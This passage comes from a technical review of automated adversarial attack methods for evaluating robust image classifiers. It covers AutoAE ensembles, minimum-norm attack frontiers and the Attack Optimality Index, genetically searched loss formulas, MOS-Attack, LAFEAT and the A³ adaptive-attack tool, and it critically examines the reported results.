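Both ensembles contain cross-entropy, DLR and the targeted margin loss, and neither contains the untargeted margin loss. This mix fits the earlier evidence that different losses break different images. The division of steps depends heavily on the norm, with DDN taking 83 percent of the steps for $\ell_2$.

The totals may understate the computation required. Liu and colleagues treat one step as one gradient computation, but AutoAE uses CAA's implementation of MultiTargeted, and in the CAA experiments each step of that attack counted as nine. At that rate, the $\ell_\infty$ ensemble's 378 MultiTargeted steps would need 3,402 gradient computations, and the whole ensemble would need about 3,700 instead of 633. This would also have affected the greedy choice, because MultiTargeted's gain per gradient computation would have been one ninth as large.

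### Results on 45 defenses

Liu and colleagues then ran the two ensembles on 45 models from the RobustBench leaderboards, adjusting only the size of the budget. The ensembles reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on 34 models and matched it on the other 11. RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found for each model. AutoAE went below this record on 29 models, equaled it on 14, and came within 0.03 points of it on the other two.

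| Dataset and norm | Models | New lowest values | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 15 | 0.01–0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 4 | 0.01–3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0.02–0.07 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0.18–1.44 |

Twenty-two of the 29 reductions are smaller than 0.1 points, and the median is 0.04, or four images out of 10,000. These are real successes, since all 45 models are deterministic, but they hardly change the models' measured robustness. On most of these models, AutoAttack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that the AutoAE ensembles could find.

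A few reductions are larger. On ImageNet they range from 0.18 to 1.44 points, even though AutoAE's construction used no ImageNet images or models. The largest lowered the robust accuracy of a model by Wong and colleagues from 26.24 to 24.80 percent. These results come from 5,000 test images. On all 50,000, the same ensemble gave robust accuracies between 0.45 points lower and 0.15 points higher, so the choice of images changes robust accuracy by about as much as several of the reductions. The reductions don't depend on that choice, because the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures are for the same 5,000 images.

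The largest reduction is on an $\ell_2$ model by Rice and colleagues, where the record fell from 67.68 to 64.40 percent. The other three new $\ell_2$ records are lower by at most 0.04 points, and on the remaining 11 models the ensemble matched AutoAttack exactly. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the large drop, which would need an independent check before anyone relied on it.

AutoAE did better than CAA on nine of the 13 models compared, by at most 0.09 points, matched it on three, and did worse on one, by 0.02 points. It also took much less work, because it used one ensemble per norm instead of a new search for each model.

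The adversarial examples also transferred better to other models. Liu and colleagues generated them on one of three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on another. In all six pairings, the second model's accuracy was 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points lower than on examples from AutoAttack.

One result in the same paper is hard to believe. Liu and colleagues had AutoAE build a third ensemble directly on the highest-ranked $\ell_\infty$ model, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and report that it reduced robust accuracy to 46.3 percent, compared with 66.53 percent for the transferred ensemble and 66.56 for the previous record. The new ensemble consisted of MultiTargeted, cross-entropy, CW and FAB. Only CW was not already in the transferred ensemble, and it uses an untargeted version of MultiTargeted's margin. Such a small change would be very unlikely to lower accuracy by another 20 points on an ordinary robust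 model. Liu and colleagues take the figure as a sign of what AutoAE can achieve on stronger defenses, but an error in the test is at least as likely. The published script counts wrong labels without separately checking the size of the perturbation, so if one attack's projection had a mistake, the script could count images changed by more than the allowed amount as successes.

### From one budget to a whole curve

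AutoAE checks whether an image is broken at a single perturbation budget. That budget is a convention, and changing it can affect which model looks more robust. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models with ten different $\ell_2$ budgets. Seventeen of the models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places as the $\ell_\infty$ budget changed.

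Their alternative is to use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB and DDN, look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. A single run gives a distance $d$ for each image, and robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is greater than $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,d_i>\epsilon\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If four images have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, robust accuracy is 75 percent at a budget of 1.5 and 25 percent at a budget of 3.5. Like any measured robust accuracy, the whole curve is an upper estimate.

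In this setting, the ensemble follows a simpler rule and keeps the smallest distance that any member found for each image. When every attack in the pool runs with its full allowance, Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. It shows the lowest robust accuracy that the pool can establish at each perturbation budget.

### The Attack Optimality Index

To measure how close a cheaper attack or ensemble comes to the frontier, Scionis and colleagues use an index from AttackBench, an earlier comparison of individual attacks. Let $\rho_a$ be the curve under attack $a$, $\rho_*$ the frontier, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The Attack Optimality Index, or AOI, is

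$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-\int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-\int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}}\rho_*(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}$ is the area under the curve of a model that no attack harms. The numerator is the area that attack $a$ removes from this area, and the denominator is the area that the whole pool removes. An index of 1, or 100 percent, means the attack's curve coincides with the frontier.

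A high index doesn't rule out a large error in robust accuracy at a particular budget. Suppose the frontier distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds 1, 2, 3.3 and 4. The area under each curve is the average distance, which is 2.5 for the frontier and 2.575 for the attack, so the index is $(4-2.575)/(4-2.5)$, or 95 percent. But at a budget of 3.1, robust accuracy is 25 percent according to the frontier and 50 percent according to the attack.

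The index also depends on the most robust image, because that image determines $\epsilon_{\min}$. If the last distance for both the attack and the frontier is 20 instead of 4, the index rises to 99.4 percent even though the attack makes the same mistake. Values in the high nineties are therefore less impressive than they look, and differences between attacks on the same model are more useful than the absolute level.

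### Dividing 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries

The pool consisted of seven minimum-norm methods, though not all of them work with every norm. One of them, $\mathrm{APGD}_{\min}$, was new. It takes steps as APGD does but shrinks an image's perturbation budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure, and it has cross-entropy and DLR versions. Every run lasted up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, because the forward and backward passes count separately. The pool also included targeted runs toward the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most methods, five runs from random starting points.

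Scionis and colleagues divide the queries with a greedy rule much like AutoAE's. At each round, the program raises one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries, choosing the change that improves the average AOI most per added query. There are three differences from AutoAE:

- The program extends an existing run and pays only for the added queries, whereas AutoAE pays for a second, longer run in full and removes the first one later.
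- It averages over 17 models instead of using one, so a peculiarity of a single model matters less.
- It considers only changes that still fit within the budget, whereas AutoAE stops as soon as its best option is too long.

The last difference wouldn't have helped in the ten-image example, because no attack that fitted into the remaining 350 steps could break image 8. Scionis and colleagues present their rule as a heuristic and don't claim a bound like AutoAE's.

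They recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. The next table shows the share of queries that went to $\mathrm{APGD}_{\min}$ with cross-entropy or DLR.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_1$ | 72.5% | 75% | 75% |
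| $\ell_2$ | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 80% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

(The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many input values change, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all changes. $\mathrm{APGD}_{\min}$ has no $\ell_0$ version.)

For $\ell_\infty$, most of the budget went to runs with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, but 3,500 of the last 4,000 queries went to PDPGD, which had received none before. Further runs with the two losses had apparently become less useful than a different kind of search. The table doesn't show that cross-entropy and DLR are the best two losses, because $\mathrm{APGD}_{\min}$ was available only with these two.

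For $\ell_\infty$, the program also gave more queries to random restarts than to targeted runs. At 12,000 queries, restarts account for 6,000 of the 7,500 queries that went to cross-entropy and DLR, while targeted runs account for 100. For $\ell_2$, however, targeted runs received 4,700 of the 12,000 queries and restarts 4,000. AutoAE, by contrast, gave 60 percent of its $\ell_\infty$ steps to MultiTargeted. The two programs had different goals and used different attacks, so their results need not agree. But part of the difference may come from how queries are counted, since here the queries of every targeted run count toward the budget.

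### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues collected 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 to build the ensembles and held out 13 for testing, with 1,000 images per model and norm. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups at every budget, so the allocations transferred well to the held-out models.

The table gives averages for the 13 test models. The robust accuracies are for the usual perturbation budgets: 12 ($\ell_1$), 0.5 ($\ell_2$) and 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 for the same norms on ImageNet.

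| Norm | AOI, AutoAttack | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at 12,000 queries, compared with AutoAttack | Models with equal or lower robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.94 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.56 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.57 | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

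The largest improvements are for $\ell_2$, and most of them come from ImageNet. The ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 to 4.8 points more than AutoAttack on three ImageNet models, while the average difference on the eight CIFAR-10 models was 0.7 points. But none of the 13 test models had been trained specifically for $\ell_2$ robustness. On the four construction models that had been, the ensemble and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.1 points. AutoAE's $\ell_2$ results are similar, matching AutoAttack's on 11 of 15 models from the $\ell_2$ leaderboard. AutoAttack seems to miss more adversarial examples when a model is attacked under a norm other than the one it was trained for, which is a less common test.

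At the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger on average. It used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the test models, depending on how quickly it broke them, whereas the largest ensemble is always allowed 12,000. Even with almost twice AutoAttack's highest query count, the ensemble left robust accuracy higher than AutoAttack did on eight of the 13 models. The largest difference was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues.

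Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison is somewhat unfair to the new ensembles, because their program optimized the whole curve while AutoAttack works at one chosen budget. An evaluator who wanted ten points on the curve would have to run AutoAttack ten times, but one run of the minimum-norm ensemble provides them all. For a single $\ell_\infty$ figure on an ordinary robust model, though, these results give little reason to replace AutoAttack.

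There is no AutoAttack baseline for $\ell_0$. The ensembles with 12,000 queries reached an AOI of 98.1 to 99.8 percent on the test models.

### Two weaknesses of the index

The frontier reflects only what the attacks in the pool can find. An ensemble with an AOI of 100 percent has found everything the other attacks can, but there may be smaller perturbations that all of them miss. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defenses that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. On such a defense, the whole pool could fail. The frontier would then be far too high, and an ensemble that failed in the same way would still score near 100 percent. The method needs only a distance for each image, so a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack could be added to the pool.

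The pool also favors the new ensembles in the comparison. They consist of members of the pool, so they can reach the frontier by using the same members that define it, whereas AutoAttack has to find the same perturbations by other means. If AutoAttack breaks an image that the pool misses, the frontier doesn't include that success.

AutoAttack's curve is also uncertain, because AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances. Scionis and colleagues instead ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. If robust accuracy is 60 percent at one budget and 40 percent at the next, the line gives 50 percent halfway between them. If the true figure there is 47 percent, the line overstates the area under the curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. If it is 53 percent, the error goes the other way.

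For $\ell_2$, AutoAttack trails by 2.4 percentage points on AOI and also does worse on direct measurements of robust accuracy. For $\ell_\infty$, the AOI difference is only 0.34 points, and the largest ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack's AOI on ten test models but its robust accuracy on only five. These results can both hold because AOI describes the whole curve, while robust accuracy describes a single point. But an advantage this small could also come partly from the interpolation, and running AutoAttack at more budgets would show whether it does.

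The nested ensembles can also save queries when comparing models, without relying on the index. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established model with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new one is better. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below the old model's everywhere, the evaluator can stop, because more queries can't raise it. Scionis and colleagues show such a case with two CIFAR-10 models. This settles the comparison at 12,000 queries but doesn't prove that the old model is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

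## Can a program discover a better loss?

AutoAE and the minimum-norm ensembles divide a budget among losses that people designed, whereas Xia and colleagues had a program write the loss. Their method, AutoLoss-AR (AR stands for adversarial risk), adapts an earlier program that searches for training losses.

### Formulas as trees

AutoLoss-AR stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are the logits $z$, the constants 0 and 1, and the one-hot label $q$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Each inner node applies one of 12 operations: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, reciprocal, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum or softmax. A tree can be up to 25 levels deep.

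Cross-entropy, for example, is a small tree that takes the softmax of $z$, then the logarithm, multiplies by $q$ and negates the result. If the softmax gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, the tree outputs (0.36, 0, 0). The program always sums the entries at the end, so the loss is 0.36.

The search method is genetic programming, a genetic algorithm that recombines expressions. It starts with 100 random trees and runs for 50 generations. A tree's fitness is the share of 1,000 images that the model misclassifies after 10-step PGD with that tree's formula as the loss. Formulas that produce invalid numbers get a fitness of zero. To pick parents, the program repeatedly draws three trees at random and keeps the fittest. It then exchanges branches between pairs with probability 0.5 and alters a tree at random with probability 0.3. A single exchange could turn $-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(z))$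 into $-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(z+\mathrm{softmax}(z)))$, which resembles one of the formulas that the search found.

If the program evaluates every tree in every generation, a search takes

$$100\times 50\times 1{,}000\times 10 = 5\times 10^{7}$$

gradient steps on single images. That is 50 times the cost of a 100-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It is also about the cost of running AutoAttack on 10,000 images that it never breaks, at Mao and colleagues' count of 4,850 gradient computations per image. The real cost may be lower, because invalid formulas can stop early and about a third of the trees pass unchanged into the next generation.

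The search changes only the loss formula in PGD. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) sets a much broader task, in which a language model receives a defense's description and code and must write the whole attack program.

### The five formulas

Xia and colleagues simplified the best results into five formulas, which they call BS1 to BS5, for "best searched." In the table, $\sigma$ is the softmax and $p=\sigma(z)$ are the class probabilities. All operations except the softmax and the maximum work entry by entry.

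| Name | Formula | Contains the label? |
|---|---|---|
| BS1 | $\exp(10\,p/\max(p))$ | no |
| BS2 | $\exp(-\max(\sigma(z+2\sigma(5z))))$ | no |
| BS3 | $\sigma(-\sigma(2z\,e^{z}))\times(\sigma(2z)+2q)$ | yes |
| BS4 | $(\sigma(\sigma(2z)+z-q)-q)^2$ | yes |
| BS5 | $\exp(-\max(\sigma(z+\exp(1+\sigma(z+e^{z})))+1))$ | no |

Surprisingly, three of the formulas don't contain the correct label. They work because an attack only needs to run on images that the model initially labels correctly. For these images, the correct class starts with the highest probability, so lowering the highest probability has the same effect as lowering the correct class's probability.

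BS1 is the easiest to follow. As long as the correct class leads, each ratio $p_i/\max(p)$ equals $e^{z_i-z_y}$, so the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{BS1}=e^{10}+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\!\big(10\,e^{\,z_i-z_y}\big)$$

The first term is constant, and each of the others grows as the probability of one wrong class approaches that of the correct class. With probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are about 22,026, 17 and 4, for a total of 22,048. With (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the second term rises to 2,981 and the total to 25,015. With (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the total is only 22,323. Cross-entropy is 0.69 in both of the last two cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas BS1 is higher when a single wrong class is almost as probable as the correct one.

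BS1 ignores the order of the classes, so (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) gives 22,048 again. Once the predicted label has changed, further steps therefore tend to push the image back toward the correct label. An attacker who uses a label-free loss should check the predicted label after every step and keep the first image that the model misclassifies. For the same reason, these losses would probably do badly against randomized defenses, where cross-entropy works well.

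Until the predicted label changes, PGD with BS2 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget takes the same steps as it would with cross-entropy on the logits $z+2\sigma(5z)$. This is because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so BS2's outer exponential has no effect on the steps, and lowering the highest probability is equivalent to raising the cross-entropy of the leading class. The extra term adds up to 2 to the leading logit when one class is clearly ahead, and splits this amount between two classes when they are close. BS5 does the same with a larger addition, of up to 4.7 relative to the other classes.

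Of the two formulas that use the label, BS4 is the squared difference between the label and a modified set of probabilities, while BS3 behaves like the 0-1 loss. When one of ten classes scores far above the rest, BS3 is about 0.12 if that class is correct and 0.25 if it is not.

### From cross-entropy to the margin

The gradients of BS1 and BS2 suggest why such formulas might work well. The next table shows the percentage of the total upward push on the wrong classes that goes to the runner-up.

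| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | BS1 | BS2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 67 | 69 | 67 | 100 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 67 | 89 | 68 | 100 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 80 | 99.9 | 97 | 100 |

While the correct class is far ahead, BS1 and BS2 divide the push among the wrong classes almost as cross-entropy does. Near the decision boundary, they give nearly all of it to the runner-up, as the margin loss does. Antoniou and colleagues got their best results from the same order, with cross-entropy first and the margin loss second, but they had to switch at a fixed step. BS1 and BS2 change gradually and separately for each image. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains their success, and BS3 and BS4 may work for other reasons.

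The two approaches give very similar results. After 100 steps, PGD with BS5 left the models of Carmon et al. and Engstrom et al. with robust accuracies of 59.84 and 50.17 percent, while the three-stage attack of Antoniou et al. with fixed steps left them with 59.97 and 50.27 percent.

### How much the formulas gained

Xia and colleagues first ran the search separately on ten adversarially trained models, eight for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100. They then attacked each model with 100-step PGD, using the best loss found for it. Robust accuracy on every model was lower than the best result from cross-entropy, margin and DLR, by 0.22 to 1.61 points. The margin loss was the strongest of these three baselines on every model, though it tied with DLR on one.

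Individual searches were less dependable. On six of the models, Xia and colleagues ran the search 15 times each, and between 8 and 12 of the 15 found a loss that beat the best hand-designed one. In total, 65 of the 90 searches succeeded. The noisy fitness measure may partly explain the failures, since half a percentage point is only five of the 1,000 images.

An evaluator can reuse the formulas instead of running the search. They transferred well when Xia and colleagues tested all five on seven CIFAR-10 models not used in the search. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at the usual budget of 8/255, with 100 steps of APGD for every loss.

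| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | BS5 | Range of all five formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.85 | 60.64 | 60.87 | 59.80 | 59.80–59.98 |
| Engstrom | 51.77 | 52.34 | 53.11 | 50.12 | 50.07–50.65 |
| Hendrycks | 57.20 | 56.39 | 57.18 | 55.17 | 55.13–55.27 |
| Rice | 56.92 | 55.33 | 56.04 | 53.86 | 53.80–54.15 |
| Wang (2019) | 61.74 | 58.12 | 58.95 | 57.31 | 57.23–57.73 |
| Wong | 45.91 | 45.95 | 47.15 | 43.62 | 43.61–44.09 |
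| Zhang (2020) | 56.78 | 54.51 | 54.77 | 53.73 | 53.72–53.88 |

Even the weakest of the five formulas beat the best standard loss on every model. BS5 alone lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the best formula for each model afterwards. The separate searches on the first ten models lowered it by less, an average of 0.7 points. The two averages come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to repeat the search for every new model.

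Xia and colleagues also tested budgets of 10/255 and 12/255, and used both PGD and APGD. With the best formula in each case, the reduction ranged from 0.8 to 2.4 points across the three budgets. Only three of the 210 results with searched losses were worse than those with the best standard loss, all on Engstrom and colleagues' model at 12/255. At 8/255, switching from PGD to APGD changed the result of a searched loss by at most 0.17 points.

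These baselines are all single untargeted losses. An attack ensemble or a targeted attack is much harder to beat, and AutoAttack's figure of 49.25 percent for Engstrom and colleagues' model is lower than any of the five formulas' figures. The formulas are therefore better suited to replacing one loss within an evaluation than to replacing the whole evaluation.

They also carry a risk on models with large logits. Multiplying the logits (20, 5, 3) by ten makes the runner-up's ratio in BS1 $e^{-150}$, which rounds to zero in single precision, so the gradient vanishes as it does for cross-entropy. BS3 and BS5 contain $e^z$, which overflows single precision once a logit passes about 88. The search could have selected against these failures only if its models had such large logits, and the published tests cover only adversarially trained models. Rescaling the logits before the attack would reduce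 the risk.

### Does the loss landscape explain the gain?

Xia and colleagues offer two explanations, based on the plots described in the first section. The searched losses may agree better with the 0-1 loss near the image, or PGD may find their high points more easily. They also observe that BS3 and BS5 resemble a smoothed version of the 0-1 loss's step.

The first explanation can't account for most of the measured gain. If an adversarial example exists, the margin loss is always highest at one, so no other formula can have a better-placed maximum. Yet the discovered losses beat the margin loss on all 17 models. That advantage must come from PGD's search, which reaches an adversarial example more often when it follows the new formulas.

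Maximizing the label-free formulas can miss an error that maximizing the margin loss would find. In the earlier example with ten classes and two possible outputs, BS1, BS2 and BS5 are all higher at the correctly classified output, as cross-entropy is, so a perfect maximizer would choose that output and miss the error. PGD may still cross the decision boundary on the way to such a point, and the attack then succeeds if the attacker saves the misclassified image.

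The plots are weak evidence for either explanation because they all use hand-picked images and Wong and colleagues' model, which had the largest gain at 8/255. A fairer test would also include images on which the standard loss succeeded and the searched one failed. It would also check whether agreement with the 0-1 loss predicts which formula does best on a new model.

### An independent test

In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared BS1 to BS4 with cross-entropy, margin, DLR and a "boosted" cross-entropy, which adds a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. They ran 50 steps of APGD with each loss on 17 RobustBench models, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. A searched loss was the strongest on every model: BS3 on eight, BS2 on seven, and BS1 and BS4 on one each. BS2 was the strongest on four of the five ImageNet models, although the original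 search had used only CIFAR images with 10 or 100 classes.

Their main contribution is a way to use all eight losses in one attack. The program keeps $K$ modified copies of the image, and each loss needs to be high on at least one copy. It then concentrates on the loss whose best value is lowest:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ \min_{i}\ \max_{k}\ L_i(x+\delta_k)$$

Suppose three losses have values of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) on the first copy and (0.2, 0.3, 0.7) on the second. Their best values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The lowest is 0.7, so the next step raises the third loss on the second copy. Guo and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, so that the other losses keep some influence and the direction doesn't change abruptly.

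With five copies, this attack was about as strong as eight separate attacks, one for each loss. The success rates differed by at most 0.10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on ImageNet, in either direction. The main benefit is therefore that the attack needs five copies instead of eight runs. The published formula weights all losses equally without rescaling them, so the attack may not use all of them in practice. BS1 is always at least 22,026 and BS2 is always below 1, so BS1 could hardly ever be the lowest loss unless the software rescales it.

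Guo and colleagues then examined which losses reached high values on the same copy. Of the most useful copies, 61.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.8 percent on ImageNet were useful for all eight losses. From the remaining patterns, they chose BS2, BS3 and BS4 for a smaller attack. With a single copy, this trio had success rates 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the trio of cross-entropy, margin and DLR on the four models they compared.

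That comparison overstates the advantage of the searched losses, because the trio of standard losses did worse than APGD with cross-entropy alone on all four models. Combining the standard losses this way seems to work badly. A stronger baseline is ACG, an attack that replaces APGD's search direction with a conjugate gradient. It used the margin loss, 100 steps and five restarts, and the searched trio beat it by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points on the three CIFAR-10 models and by 1.9 on the ImageNet model. These results support the claim that the formulas transfer, including to ImageNet, though the improvement over a standard loss in a well-run attack is again around one or two points.

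### LAFEAT: a loss learned from the model's own layers

All the losses so far use only the final logits, but an attack can also use the intermediate results, or features, that a network computes before them. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the intermediate layers of adversarially trained models were still highly vulnerable to small perturbations. Its Latent Attack performed comparably to PGD on several datasets.

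Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, turn the features into part of the attack loss. They attach a small classifier to each intermediate block of the network. It averages every feature channel over all positions in the image, then applies a linear layer that produces one logit per class:

$$h^{(l)} = \mathrm{pool}(x^{(l)})\,\phi^{(l)}+\eta^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ are the features after block $l$, and $\phi^{(l)}$ and $\eta^{(l)}$ are the parameters to be learned. A block with 640 channels and ten classes requires 6,410 parameters. Yu and colleagues train these classifiers with ordinary gradient descent and keep the original network frozen, so the defense under test doesn't change.

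Training requires labeled images. Yu and colleagues used the defense's own training set, but they report that the images under attack work almost as well if there are enough of them. Training needs little computation. Ten passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 500,000 forward passes, about as many as the full attack uses on 83 images it fails to break.

The attack mixes the final logits $z$ with the logits $h$ of one intermediate classifier. It divides each set by the correct class's lead in that set, $d_z$ or $d_h$, and applies cross-entropy to the result:

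$$L=\mathrm{CE}\!\left((1-\beta)\,\frac{z}{d_z}+\beta\,\frac{h}{d_h}\right)$$

The division is the same rescaling that Yu and Xu later developed into MIFPE, with $T=1$. The weight $\beta$ sets the intermediate classifier's influence and drops to zero once that classifier gives a wrong label, because only the final label determines whether the attack succeeds.

For example, suppose the final logits are (8, 4, 2) and the intermediate ones are (3, 2, 2.5), with the first class correct. The correct class leads by 4 and 0.5, so the rescaled logits are (2, 1, 0.5) and (6, 4, 5). The final logits alone would give the second class 62 percent of the upward push. With $\beta=0.5$, the mixture is (4, 2.5, 2.75), and the attack favors the third class instead, with 56 percent.

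To choose a block, the attacker can try each one at $\beta=0.5$ and keep the most effective. The second-to-last block was usually the best, so this step is often unnecessary. One exception was the model by Mustafa and colleagues, where the sixth block from the end worked best. The best $\beta$ also varies between defenses, so the program tries several values. It then repeats the attack with each wrong class as a target and stops as soon as the image is misclassified. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and falls steadily to zero.

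### How much do the intermediate layers add?

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 CIFAR-10 and four CIFAR-100 defenses. With six values of $\beta$ and 100 steps per run, it needed at most 6,000 forward passes per CIFAR-10 image and gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 24 models. The difference was 0.06 to 0.17 percentage points on the CIFAR-100 models and the 12 CIFAR-10 models with the highest robust accuracy. It was 0.22 to 2.26 points on the other eight CIFAR-10 models, most of which use less standard defenses. A version with up to 100,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.10 points.

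The largest drops in the paper are measured from the defenses' published figures. LAFEAT reduced the robust accuracy of a model trained with manifold regularization, which encourages outputs to vary smoothly, from the published 77.68 percent to 0.22 percent. But AutoAttack had already reduced it to 1.35 percent without using any intermediate layers.

Besides using intermediate layers, LAFEAT differs from ordinary PGD in its rescaled loss, shrinking steps and targeted runs. To separate the effects of these four changes, Yu and colleagues tried all 16 combinations on 14 defenses. The other three changes together beat AutoAttack on nine defenses, and adding the layers raised this to all 14. They report that adding the layers lowered average accuracy more than adding any other change, whichever changes were already in place. That average includes several unusual defenses, on which the layers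 may matter far more than on ordinary models.

A second experiment better shows the effect on an ordinary robust model. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet, whose robust accuracy was 47.06 percent under 100-step PGD, 41.21 percent under LAFEAT without the intermediate layers, and 41.05 percent with them. The layers contributed 0.16 points of the roughly six-point reduction, and the rest came from changes that any attack on the final logits could adopt.

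They also trained a second WideResNet whose intermediate classifiers were trained to withstand attack as well. Its robust accuracy under the full LAFEAT attack was 41.26 percent, 0.21 points higher than the first model's. They trained only one model of each kind, so a difference this small could be due to chance in training.

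## Can the attack be fitted automatically to an unfamiliar defense?

The searches described above choose attacks, budgets or losses but leave the network unmodified. This is enough for most adversarially trained models. Other defenses compress the image before classifying it, refuse to label suspicious images, or add randomness to every evaluation. To break them, an attacker may need a different loss, a different algorithm and a modified copy of the network. Researchers usually build such adaptive attacks by hand. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defenses this way and needed nine different losses. The creators of all 13 had already tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak.

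*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces A³ (Adaptive AutoAttack), a tool that automates part of this work. (A different group, led by Liu, published a 2022 method with nearly the same name and the same abbreviation.) A³ has access to the defended model's code but not to its training data or training method. It builds an attack by combining attack algorithms, changes to the network, and losses.

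### The building blocks

The pool contains eight algorithms: FGSM, PGD, APGD, CW, FAB, Square Attack, DeepFool and NES. DeepFool, like FAB, moves the image toward an estimated decision boundary, and NES estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Each algorithm has its own adjustable settings. For example, PGD can take 20 to 200 steps and APGD 20 to 500, and both can average up to 40 gradients per step for randomized defenses. Yao and colleagues kept weak attacks such as FGSM because a detector may overlook an image that a weak attack has changed.

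A³ can also modify the network to restore useful gradients. It can remove a layer whose input and output have the same dimensions, or keep the layer and replace only its gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to one decimal place, so 0.37 becomes 0.4. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow. With BPDA, the forward pass still rounds, but the backward pass treats the filter as if its output equaled its input. The slope is then 1, which approximates the filter well over larger changes. For example, raising the input from 0.37 to 0.47 raises the output from 0.4 to 0.5.

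A³ can replace the gradient of a layer in the defense with that of the identity function, a small linear convolution or a two-layer convolutional network with a nonlinear step between the layers. It trains the two convolutional substitutes to imitate the original layer. The best substitute depends on the defense. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a string of bits, which is a nonlinear operation. Under a 50-step APGD attack, a model with this defense had a robust accuracy of 18.5 percent when the attack used the identity, 8.9 percent with the linear convolution and 3.7 percent with the two-layer network. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best because the trained substitutes can overfit when they have little data.

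A³ uses the modified network only to generate images. It then tests each image on the original model, so removing a layer can't produce a false success.

The loss depends on four choices:

- It can be untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the targeted and untargeted versions.
- Its formula can be cross-entropy, the margin (which Yao and colleagues call the hinge loss), DLR, or simply $-z_y$, which lowers the correct class and ignores the others.
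- It can use logits or probabilities.
- It can also match features instead of pushing toward a label. The logit-matching loss, for example, moves the image's logits toward those of an ordinary image from the target class, which may help against a detector that looks for unusual outputs.

With logit matching as a fifth formula, this gives 27 losses. Four formulas have six versions each, and cross-entropy has three because it always uses probabilities. Some combinations, such as DLR on probabilities, make little sense, but A³ relies on the search to discard them.

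### How the search works

A³ first runs APGD with cross-entropy on every version of the network that gradient replacements and layer removals can produce, and keeps the version that gives the strongest attack. This part of the search is exhaustive but takes only a small share of the total time.

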